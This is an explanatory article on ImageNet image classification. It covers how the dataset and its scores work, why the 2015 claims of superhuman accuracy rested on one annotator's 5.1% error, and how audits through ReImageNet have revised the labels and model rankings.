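# Superhuman ImageNet accuracy and image classifiers' failures under distribution shift

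## What ImageNet tests and how its scores are computed

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, first released in 2009, that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph. A yearly competition using part of the collection began in 2010, and its score became the standard measure of progress in computer vision. In early 2015 a Microsoft system reached an error rate of 4.94%, compared with an estimated 5.1% for a person, according to *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, an article by Eckel on the company's website. Later studies found that classifiers made many more mistakes on photographs from outside the test, sometimes on photographs that differed only slightly from those in it.

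Both findings can be true. Whether they conflict depends on what a high ImageNet score measured and what it predicted about performance on other images. Both of these depend on how the organisers chose the photographs and marked the answers.

### How the organisers built the dataset

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet was built. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". By August 2014 ImageNet held about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. The competition uses only 1,000 of these categories, known as classes, which cover household objects, vehicles, buildings, foods and many animals. The organisers included 120 dog breeds because they wanted to test fine distinctions. An earlier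 competition, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes, with a single one for dogs.

Nearly everyone uses the 2012 version of ImageNet. It has 1,281,167 images for training classifiers and two sets for evaluating them: 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class).

The team searched for pictures by typing the WordNet synonyms for each class into several image search engines. They widened the search by adding a word from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog") and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Because search engines return many irrelevant pictures, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to filter the results. Each worker read a definition of one class, with a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the candidate pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture,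 and the team kept it if a convincing majority said yes. The number of votes needed varied by class. A supposed Burmese cat might need five votes, for example, while a picture for the class "cat" would need fewer.

The workers' task was easier than the classifier's, and different in kind. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out, nobody asked the workers to choose among the 1,000 classes, and they did not know what the other classes were. They only confirmed or rejected a label that the search query had already fixed. If a search for "desk" turned up a desk buried in computer equipment, the workers would agree that it contained a desk, and "desk" became the one recorded label. A classifier given the same picture has to guess which of several objects somebody once searched for. (The organisers' own check found 5 wrong labels in 1,500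 test images, a much lower rate than later audits reported.)

### Why most papers report the validation set

Since 2011 the organisers have kept the labels of the test images secret. To get a test score, a team uploads its predictions to a server, and the organisers ask teams to submit no more than twice a week. The validation labels are public, so anyone can compute a validation score as often as they like. Most publications therefore report the validation score, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) still describe validation accuracy as the most widely reported number in visual recognition in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

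Researchers also use the validation set to choose between designs, keeping the ones that score well. Over years, this could produce classifiers that fit these 50,000 pictures better than pictures in general, which would inflate their scores. This problem is called adaptive overfitting. The secret test labels were meant to prevent it, and checking for it requires photographs that no one has used before.

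### Three ways to mark an answer

Each ImageNet image has one label, because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a classifier cannot tell which of the two the label names. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore allowed classifiers five guesses per image.

Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the recorded label. In symbols, let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if guess $j$ for image $i$ matches the label and 1 if it does not. Then, over $N$ images,

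$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

An image's top-5 error is 0 if any of the classifier's five guesses matches the recorded label. Top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of images for which the classifier's best guess matches the label. The organisers also tried a measure that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All of these measures ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 the competition used only top-5 error.

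Multi-label accuracy came later. Reviewers re-examine each image and decide which of the 1,000 labels are correct for it, and a single guess counts as right if it matches any of them.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph labelled "desk" that also shows a monitor and a coffee mug, among much else. A simpler, imaginary picture shows a desk with a computer keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug on it, and nothing else that belongs to an ImageNet class. Its recorded label is "desk", but reviewers would accept any of the four names. Four imaginary classifiers would score as follows.

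| Best guess | Other four guesses | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desk | keyboard, mouse, monitor, printer | right | right | right |
| keyboard | desk, mouse, coffee mug, monitor | wrong | right | right |
| coffee mug | keyboard, mouse, monitor, printer | wrong | wrong | right |
| printer | monitor, desk, laptop, mouse | wrong | right | wrong |

Both of the older measures count "coffee mug" as wrong, even though a mug is plainly visible in the picture. There is no printer in the picture, but top-5 counts the classifier that answered "printer" as correct because "desk" was among its other guesses. The extra guesses help most where classes look alike. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, and Shankar and colleagues observe that a classifier that can tell a turtle from other animals can simply list all five.

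Across the 72 classifiers studied, the median multi-label score was 8.9 percentage points above top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below top-5. The classifiers ranked almost the same on all three measures. Top-1 accuracy is therefore a decent guide to which of two classifiers is better, but it typically understates how often they name something that is in the picture.

Multi-label accuracy comes closer to that, but it depends on who decides what counts as correct. Shankar and colleagues had three reviewers judge all 182,597 distinct answers that the 72 classifiers gave. Volkov and colleagues asked their annotators to record the objects that stand out at first glance and leave out those recognisable only after zooming in. The same classifier could score differently under the two schemes. Neither score is comparable with the single-label figures of the past decade, because an image with several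 acceptable answers is easier to get right.

A statement that a classifier is "95% accurate on ImageNet" means little unless readers know whether the figure is top-1 or top-5 accuracy. The best classifier in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 83% top-1 and 96% top-5 on the same validation images. The 2015 comparison with a person used top-5 error.

### What a test score predicts

Researchers count a classifier's mistakes on a test set, a group of images held back from training. They hold these images back because a program could memorise every training image and its label and still classify new ones no better than chance.

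The reasoning is that of an opinion poll. Recht and colleagues set it out formally. Suppose that some process produces pairs of an image $x$ and a label $y$, and write $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of pairs that it produces. What one would like to know about a classifier $f$ is its error rate over everything the process could produce:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

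Researchers can't compute the error rate of $f$ over $\mathcal{D}$, so they estimate it with the error rate on a finite sample $S$. If $S$ is a random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ and nobody used $S$ to choose $f$, the two rates differ only by chance. For 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point in either direction, and for the 50,000 validation images it is narrower.

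This guarantee is strong, but it covers only further images from the same process. For ImageNet, those are photographs that people put on the web, that a search engine returned for a particular word, and that a majority of paid workers approved. The guarantee does not extend to frames from a security camera or a snapshot of someone's untidy kitchen. A high score may still be good evidence about accuracy on those pictures, but only to the extent that they resemble the test images, and the statistics do not measure that resemblance.

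Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a phone app trained to identify trees from photographs taken in July would get an excellent score on held-out July photographs. That score wouldn't show how well the app could identify the same trees in January, when their leaves are gone.

ImageNet's training images differ mildly in distribution from its validation and test images. The team collected the validation and test images together and split them at random, but only after collecting the training images. The gap was up to three years, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024). The training images came from several search engines, while nearly all the validation images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. These differences may do no harm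 for most classes, but in the "canoe" class, Kisel and colleagues found mostly canoes among the training images and only kayaks among the validation images. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires.

A classifier can also get the right answer by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails under other conditions. Tsipras and colleagues describe a likely example in ImageNet's "pickelhaube" class, named after a spiked military helmet. Photographs in this class often show a soldier wearing the helmet, and annotators tend to see the uniform as the main object, even though "military uniform" is a separate class. Classifiers still predict "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned that uniforms are common in pictures with that label, while the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform".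 This explanation is inferred from the pattern of correct answers. Altering the pictures to see whether the answers change would test it more directly.

An ordinary held-out test is poor at detecting shortcuts. The validation images were collected in much the same way as the training images, so the same cue works on both, and an answer based on the uniform scores the same as one based on the helmet. The difference shows only when conditions change and the cue disappears. Even then, a fall in accuracy on new photographs does not by itself show that the classifier relied on a shortcut, because the new photographs might be harder for everyone, including people, or have worse labels. Much of the later research is about distinguishing these explanations.

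### How to read a change in a score

The same drop in accuracy can look large or small depending on how it is calculated. When Recht and colleagues tested classifiers on newly collected photographs, the top-1 accuracy of the classifier with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. That is a drop of 10.7 percentage points, or 13% of the original accuracy. Its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, an increase of more than 60%.

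The choice between percentage points and relative change can alter a comparison. AlexNet, a much older classifier, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on the same photographs. Its loss of 12.5 percentage points is only slightly bigger than the newer classifier's, but its relative loss of 22% is far bigger. Authors often write "an 11% drop" when they mean 11 points, so it helps to look for the two underlying scores.

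AlexNet won the competition in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data), almost ten points ahead of the runner-up. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the winning error then fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, a total drop of 9.7 points, or 59% in relative terms. Microsoft reached 4.94% within months, and by December 2015 a single network had reached 4.49% on the validation set. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes that result as the point where machines passed the best human score on record.

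## The 2015 claims of superhuman accuracy and the human score behind them

In February 2015, two research teams reported that their programs had beaten people at ImageNet. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft compared their 4.94% top-5 error with the human 5.1%, a figure they took from the competition organisers. Five days later, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) at Google reported 4.82% on the same test images in *Batch Normalization*.

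Both papers are mainly about how to train neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The Microsoft team designed a more flexible artificial neuron and a better way to choose a network's starting values. The Google team rescaled the signals passing between a network's layers, which let one network reach its old accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Neither team tested any people. The human score they used came from a small experiment run the year before.

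### How the researchers and the press worded the claim

The Microsoft paper's subtitle is "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but its text is more careful. In it, He and colleagues claimed to be the first to surpass humans "on this visual recognition challenge". They explained that the 5.1% human error rate was an estimate for one well-trained annotator, based on 1,500 images. They also said their result did not show that "machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". With everyday objects, they wrote, machines "still have obvious errors in cases that are trivial for humans".

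Ioffe and Szegedy qualified their claim much less. In the abstract, they describe their network as "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", and in the body they add only the word "estimated". The plural "raters" is misleading because the 5.1% was one person's score.

In Microsoft's own article, Eckel led with the claim that the system had "for the first time eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify ImageNet's objects, then quoted the researchers' caveats at length. Jian Sun, one of the researchers, said that people never confuse a sheep with a cow, while computers sometimes do. Computers were better than people at telling one breed of sheep from another.

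Some reporters kept the qualification. Engadget's headline was *Microsoft's imaging tech is (sometimes) better than you at spotting objects* (2015), and VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* described the system as ahead "by one metric". Others dropped it. Johnson (2015), in *Microsoft, Google Beat Humans at Image Recognition*, listed the result with chess, poker and the quiz show Jeopardy, and told readers to "check that one off the list, too". KitGuru's *Computers are now better than you at recognising stuff* gave 5.1% as the error rate that people have "on average".

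### Where the 5.1% came from

The human score came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the organisers' paper. In 2014 a Google network called GoogLeNet won the competition with a top-5 error of 6.7%, and Karpathy wanted to know how a person would do. He described the test that September in a blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014).

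He built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. The list grouped related classes, such as motor vehicles, and the annotator could search it by typing. For each picture, the annotator clicked on five classes, the same number of guesses a classifier gets.

Finding people who could do this was the hard part. Karpathy considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers or paid undergraduates, then held a labelling party for members of his own laboratory, but even those who had worked with the dataset for years struggled. When he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 classes to about 100, people still got 13% to 15% of the pictures wrong. He eventually did the work himself, practising on 500 validation images and then labelling 1,500 test images. He averaged about one test image a minute, or about 25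 hours in total, though some dogs took him several minutes each.

Of the 1,500 images, Karpathy got 76 wrong (5.1%) and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong (6.8%). Russakovsky and colleagues tested whether the gap could be luck and reported a p-value of 0.022, meaning that two equally accurate annotators would produce a gap this large in Karpathy's favour about 2% of the time. Their test didn't account for both having labelled the same images. Only Karpathy was right on 72 images, and only GoogLeNet was right on 46. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this lopsided in his favour would happen only about 1% of the time. The evidence that he beat GoogLeNet is therefore good, and a little stronger than the paper suggests.

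A second annotator did much worse, practising on 100 images and then getting 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. GoogLeNet was already well ahead of this person in 2014, with an error rate of 5.8% on the same images. In almost half of the human errors, the annotator had not noticed that the right class was on the list.

After the February results came out, Karpathy added a note to his post. "Human accuracy is not a point", he wrote, but lies on a curve, along which people move by spending more effort or gaining expertise. His labmates, who had little training or patience, had error rates of up to 15%, compared with his 5.1%. He thought a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. Nobody had measured either figure. He estimated them by going through his own mistakes and judging which ones would be easy to fix.

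His error counts make the estimate plausible. Of his 76 errors, 50 came from not knowing a breed or species, overlooking a class, or having too few examples to learn from. If experts avoided all 50, the other 26 would give an error rate of 1.7%.

There is also a little direct evidence that a group would do better. Karpathy and the second annotator both labelled 204 of the images, and both were wrong on only five (2.4%). GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 4.9%. But counting an image as correct if either person got it right in effect gives the pair ten guesses, while a pair working together would have to agree on five.

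It is still reasonable to compare these systems with a group of people, because each system combined the predictions of six networks. The Google team also had every network classify 144 crops of each image and pooled the answers. On the validation images, one of Google's networks had an error rate of 7.82% with a single crop and 5.82% with all 144. Microsoft's best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. No single network in either paper had an error rate as low as Karpathy's.

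### The size of the lead

Karpathy's score is an estimate from a sample, and another 1,500 pictures would have given him a somewhat different one. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way:

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times 0.949}{1500}}\approx 0.011$$

That is 1.1 percentage points, so his error rate over all such pictures could plausibly be anything from 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's figure is precise to within about 0.13 points because it is based on 100,000 images.

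The Microsoft network's error rate of 4.94% was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's. At that rate it would get about 74 of 1,500 images wrong, and Google's network, at 4.82%, would get about 72 wrong. Karpathy got 76 wrong. A difference of two to four images is too small to show whether either network was better than he was, and the organisers found five wrong labels in the same sample. To reduce the margin of error on his own score to 0.16 points, Karpathy would have had to label about 72,000 images, which would take 1,200 hours at one a minute.

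The interval also accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for how Karpathy compares with other people, which is a far larger source of uncertainty. The two annotators' scores differed by almost seven points, more than forty times Microsoft's lead. The February results suggest that machines had matched one diligent, well-practised person and were far ahead of people with less practice. They did not show that machines could beat the best people. When Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people in 2020, using multi-label accuracy, only models from that year matched the best of them.

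### Different kinds of mistakes

The person and the machine had similar scores but made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the errors on the 1,500 images by hand, according to their apparent cause. The table leaves out errors attributed to wrong labels and to various rarer causes.

| Apparent cause | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar breeds or species apart | 28 | 7 |
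| Not realising that the class was on the list | 18 | none given |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | none given |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a sketch or a plush toy | 0 | 6 |

Most of Karpathy's errors were failures of knowledge or memory. He could see that a picture showed a dog but might not know which of 120 breeds it was. In other cases he forgot that a class existed, though the label was usually obvious once someone pointed it out. A shortage of examples could also lead to errors. If all 13 sample pictures of kelpies, an Australian sheepdog breed, show black dogs, an annotator may rule the breed out for a brown dog, although kelpies can be brown.

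GoogLeNet's errors were more often failures to see what was in the picture. It missed an ant on the stem of a flower and sunglasses on a standing person. People use the rest of the scene to interpret such pictures. For example, a few wisps of feather near someone's hand are probably part of a quill, even if the hand hides most of it. The network also had trouble with the shadow of a child on a swing and a computer-generated scorpion. Other failures involved rotated pictures, extreme close-ups, and objects that people would identify by reading their labels, such as a plain container marked "face powder".

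The counts for these categories are rough because people looked at the errors afterwards and decided what had gone wrong. The figure for filters is the weakest because it only counts misclassified pictures that had a filter, and the paper doesn't give the number of filtered pictures that GoogLeNet got right. Applying filters to pictures it had already classified correctly would be a better test of whether they caused the errors.

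The list applies to GoogLeNet. The 2015 networks were better but still had some of the same weaknesses. The network built by He and colleagues made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, but got 49% of the "letter opener" pictures wrong, 38% of "spotlight" and 36% of "restaurant". They attributed these errors to pictures with several objects, small objects, and classes whose members look very different from one another. For the spotlights, they thought the network lacked people's understanding of context.

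The choice of classes therefore has a large effect on whether the human or the network scores better. Dog breeds make up 12% of the classes and, because every class has the same number of test images, 12% of the score. If the organisers had asked only for "dog", "monkey" or "bird", and all the errors over breeds and species had disappeared, Karpathy's error would have fallen from 5.1% to 3.2% and GoogLeNet's only from 6.8% to 6.3%, almost doubling his lead. The Microsoft team published no such breakdown for its own network, but it would probably have had a higher error than Karpathy with these broader classes.

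Fine distinctions are still a real visual skill, and for some purposes the most valuable one. A program that can only label a photograph "flower" is little use to someone trying to identify a wild flower. Kaiming He and colleagues show pictures that their network correctly classified as a komondor (a Hungarian sheepdog with a corded coat) and a yellow lady's slipper (an orchid), and most people couldn't name either.

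### How the rules favoured the machine

A network trained on ImageNet scores all 1,000 classes for every picture, so no class is left out and every guess is on the list. Karpathy had to learn the list, and about a quarter of his errors came from gaps in his knowledge of it. The network's training set also has nearly 1,300 pictures per class on average, while Karpathy's interface showed 13 beside each class name.

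This advantage mostly disappears outside the test. People can name things that aren't on any list of classes, or say that they don't know what they are looking at. A network with 1,000 outputs assigns every picture to one of its 1,000 classes, even if the picture shows none of them. ImageNet doesn't test this because every picture in it belongs to at least one class.

Being allowed five guesses also helps people, especially when a picture contains several objects. But a network needs no extra work to produce them, because it has already scored every class and its guesses are the five highest scores. A person who is unsure about a terrier has to scroll through the breeds and compare pictures, and may still not narrow the candidates to five. The Microsoft network's extra guesses included both similar classes and other objects in the picture. For a coucal, a kind of cuckoo, it also listed other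 birds, and for a horse-drawn cart it also listed the minibus in the scene.

Top-5 error also doesn't show how often a network's first choice was wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy report that their ensemble of six networks had a top-5 error of 4.9% and a top-1 error of 20.1% on the validation images. For about 15% of the images, the recorded label was among guesses two to five. Like other top-1 figures, 20.1% overstates how often the first choice was really wrong. Karpathy's experiment reported only top-5 error, so there is no human top-1 figure to compare with the networks' 20.1%.

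In other respects the comparison favored the human. Karpathy had example pictures, a search box and unlimited time, and he practiced far more than almost anyone else would have. An ordinary person using the same web page would very probably have lost to GoogLeNet, let alone to its successors.

### Rapid progress, and a breach of the rules

The classifiers' progress can be measured without the human score. Microsoft's classifier made about 1,700 fewer mistakes than GoogLeNet on the same 100,000 test images, a difference of 1.7 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. Google's team did slightly better than Microsoft with a different method. A few years earlier, Karpathy had tested himself on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and scored 94% when the best program scored 77%. By September 2014 programs had reached about 92%. He predicted then that people would soon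 need a great deal of effort, expertise and time to beat the best ImageNet classifiers. Five months later he wrote that he was astonished at how quickly his own ImageNet score had been beaten.

Microsoft won the December 2015 competition with a 152-layer network whose top-5 accuracy was above 96%, according to NVIDIA's *GPUs Help Microsoft Build Record-Breaking Image Recognition System* (2015). Its error rate of less than 4% is below the range that sampling error allows for Karpathy's score, which is good evidence that the network was better at the test than he was.

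One competitor in this race, the Chinese company Baidu, broke the limit on submissions to ImageNet's test server. In June 2015 ImageNet's organisers announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit results at least 200 times in less than six months. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. In one five-day period in March, the team made more than 40 submissions. The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked Baidu to stay out of the competition for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu later dismissed a team leader who, the company said, had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

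Extra submissions make adaptive overfitting more likely, because a team can report whichever of many similar versions scores best. By a rough calculation, if 200 systems all had a true error rate of 5% and made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would have a measured error rate about 0.2 points below its true rate. That is more than the lead over Karpathy that Microsoft had announced in February. Baidu's gain from luck was probably smaller, because its versions resembled one another and would have shared most of their mistakes.

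## Audits of ImageNet's labels

An audit of a test set is a second round of labelling. Auditors gather possible labels for each image, people decide which ones are right, and the auditors then rescore the classifiers. People can't keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so auditors usually let classifiers suggest the labels. To save work, early auditors also skipped most images on which the classifiers agreed with the recorded label.

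With this shortcut, nobody looks again at an image whose recorded label is wrong if the classifiers repeat that label. An audit of this kind finds correct answers that the old labels counted as mistakes but misses the errors that classifiers share with the labels, so it tends to make classifiers look better.

### Audits from 2020 to 2022

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six classifiers to suggest labels for the 50,000 validation images. The researchers kept the recorded label where all six classifiers agreed with it, which left 24,889 images to check. Five raters judged whether each suggested label was present in each of these images. A statistical model combined their votes, allowing for how often each rater seemed to make mistakes. This produced 57,553 "reassessed labels", or ReaL, for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no label and were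 excluded from the test.

Classifiers scored higher on the ReaL labels, but the differences between good ones shrank. Among the weaker half of the classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on ReaL. Among the stronger half it went with only 0.51. A classifier called Noisy Student led another, BiT-L, by 0.83 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on ReaL. (BiT-L was one of the six that suggested labels, so raters saw its best guess for every image they checked. Noisy Student had no such help, which may account for some of its lost lead.)

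Beyer and colleagues also graded the original labels as if they were a classifier's predictions. The labels scored 90.02%, slightly below both Noisy Student and BiT-L.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged 5,440 suspicious validation images, and crowd workers rejected the recorded label on 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the validation set. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the other 44,560 images. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), ecologists helped check 13,450 images from 269 classes, mostly wild animals, and found a higher error rate of 12%, with more than 90% of labels wrong in some classes.

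By 2022 the best classifiers made so few mistakes that people could review every one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, took a large Google classifier and the 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had already collected multiple labels. On these images, 676 of the classifier's answers counted as mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all, sometimes at length. To settle whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and then searched for pictures of that city's taxis. (It was.)

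The panel decided that about 44% of the 676 answers were correct or unclear, or that the recorded label was wrong. It rated about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes as "major", meaning obviously wrong to someone who knows the classes. In one major mistake, the classifier labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes made up 23% of the original 676 answers and less than 1% of the images.

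In most of the 378 mistakes, the classifier confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In about 14% of the 378, the panel thought it had relied on misleading cues. For example, it answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, for which they relabelled the entire validation set, including the images on which classifiers and recorded labels agree. They trained seven annotators, none of them an expert on wildlife, and gave them groups of related classes, usually fewer than ten per group. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its photographs and wrote down what each class contained in practice, which often differed from what its name suggested. The "tiger cat" photographs, for example, show striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

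The annotators then drew a box around each object and named it, with suggestions from two models on screen. The team secretly gave the same images to several annotators to see whether they agreed, and revised the rules as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team is still making a second pass through all the images, with suggestions from newer models, but expects it to change little.

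| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, and the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for the images in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which total 2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886 = 6,036, or about 12% of the set. The organisers' check of the test images had put the error rate at only 0.3%. Those images came from the same pool, so the difference must come mainly from how people checked them.

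The 12% depends partly on how auditors treat misnamed classes. When most photographs in a class don't match its name, auditors can either call the labels wrong or rename the class. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename. Nearly all the "black-footed ferret" photographs, for instance, show domestic ferrets, so an auditor who kept the old name would have to call almost all of the class's labels wrong.

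The share of images with several valid labels depends even more on the audit's method. Earlier audits put it between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, and attribute the higher figure to their original instruction, which they later dropped, to label every object an annotator could find.

The new labels contain errors too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, describe a check on an earlier version that covered 625 classes. They took images where the annotators had rejected the original label and OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators. The annotators then reviewed several suggested answers without knowing the source of each. In about half the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer in place of their own or alongside it. These images were unusually hard, so the error rate across the whole set should be far lower. But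 the corrected labels are least reliable on the images where they differ from the old ones.

### Scores on the corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues tested three kinds of model. Supervised classifiers learn from images labeled from a fixed list of classes, in this case ImageNet's. Vision-language models learn to match images with text from many sources, and can pick the class name that best fits an image without training on those classes. Multimodal language models, such as GPT-5.4, take images as input and answer in words. The table shows the share of top guesses that were correct, excluding the 1,886 images with no valid class.

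| Model | Kind | Original labels | Corrected labels | One class, original label right | One class, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | vision-language model | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised classifier | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
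| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised classifier | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | supervised classifier | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

Accepting several labels for an image raises GPT-5.4's score by five points. It barely raises the score of EVA-02, the best classifier on the original labels, although the change should by itself raise every score.

EVA-02's total rose by only about 24 images under the new labels, although many more of its answers were rescored. On the 4,150 images where the original label is wrong and another class is right, EVA-02 gave a right answer about 1,400 times, and the old labels counted all of those as mistakes. Nearly 1,400 or more answers that used to count as right must therefore now count as wrong, and all of them must have matched a label the annotators rejected.

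Annotators may occasionally have copied the language models' suggestions, which were used in the second pass, and this could have contributed to those models' gains. But GPT-4o still gained six points when Kisel and colleagues tested it against labels from before that pass, when annotators had seen suggestions only from other kinds of model.

### How a classifier learns labelling habits

ImageNet's training and validation labels both began as search terms. Supervised training rewards a classifier for predicting the recorded label, whatever else is in the picture. If a search engine returns slightly different-looking photographs for "desktop computer" and "monitor", the classifier can learn to predict which search term returned a photograph.

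Beyer and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn the biases in ImageNet's labels, using images for which several labels are correct. They calculated how often an unbiased classifier, choosing at random among the correct labels, would match the label ImageNet recorded. For "desktop computer", it would match 29.9% of the time, because most of those images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student matched 71.1% of the time. For "convertible", the unbiased classifier would match 73.0% of the time, and Noisy Student matched 97.6%.

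Random choice is a low baseline, though. If the recorded label usually names the most prominent object, a classifier can beat random choice by naming that object, without having learned anything about how ImageNet was put together. Prominence can't fully explain why classifiers beat random choice, because when Tsipras and colleagues asked people which labels were valid for an image, another label did at least as well as the recorded one in nearly 40% of images.

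Beyer and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained a standard classifier for ten times as long as usual. Its accuracy on the original labels barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.9%, while its accuracy on ReaL labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. The extra training seems to have made the classifier worse at naming what was in the pictures but not at matching the original labels.

Classifiers can learn wrong labels as well as arbitrary ones. Kisel and colleagues' figures for 625 classes include 2,972 images where the original label is wrong and another is right. EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on about 61% of these images and gave a right answer on 28%. For GPT-4o, both figures are about 38%. Some of the repeated errors probably occurred because the images are hard to identify, since a classifier may mistake a snake for the same wrong species as the original workers did. But EVA-02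 is much more accurate than GPT-4o on ordinary images, so it is hard to see why it would repeat more of the wrong labels unless it had learned from similar errors in training.

A classifier can learn this way only if the photographs in the two classes differ visibly. ImageNet has a class "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires, and a class "sunglasses", but the photographs in both show the same eyewear. Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers did little better than chance on pairs of classes that people could not tell apart.

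### Why a more general model scores lower

GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by almost 14 points on the corrected labels, even though it can read the text in a photograph and answer questions about it, which EVA-02 can't do. Bad labels don't explain the gap, because on images with one class and an undisputed label, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%.

EVA-02 probably does better largely because it was trained for this exact task. Its training data included more than a thousand labelled examples of a typical class, and many of the classes are obscure species. It also learned how ImageNet uses labels such as "tiger cat", while GPT-5.4 has to rely on the ordinary meanings of words. The test measures how well a model recognizes 1,000 particular categories, and a model that is much more capable overall can still be worse at this.

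The answer format can also affect measured accuracy. EVA-02 always picks one of the 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues let GPT-5.4 describe the main object freely, then used a second program to choose the class name closest in meaning. This second step can match a sensible description to the wrong class.

Kisel and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. In each test, they gave GPT-4o the same 625 images, one per class, and marked its answers against the original labels. It scored 99.6% when it chose from four answers, three of them random, and 90.7% when the wrong answers were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. It scored about 75% when it chose from all 1,000 class names.

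GPT-4o scored about five points lower when it answered freely than when it chose from the full list, provided that the researchers matched any free answer outside the list to its nearest class. Qwen3-VL scored two points higher with free answers, so adding five points to GPT-5.4's score to adjust for the answer format might not be accurate.

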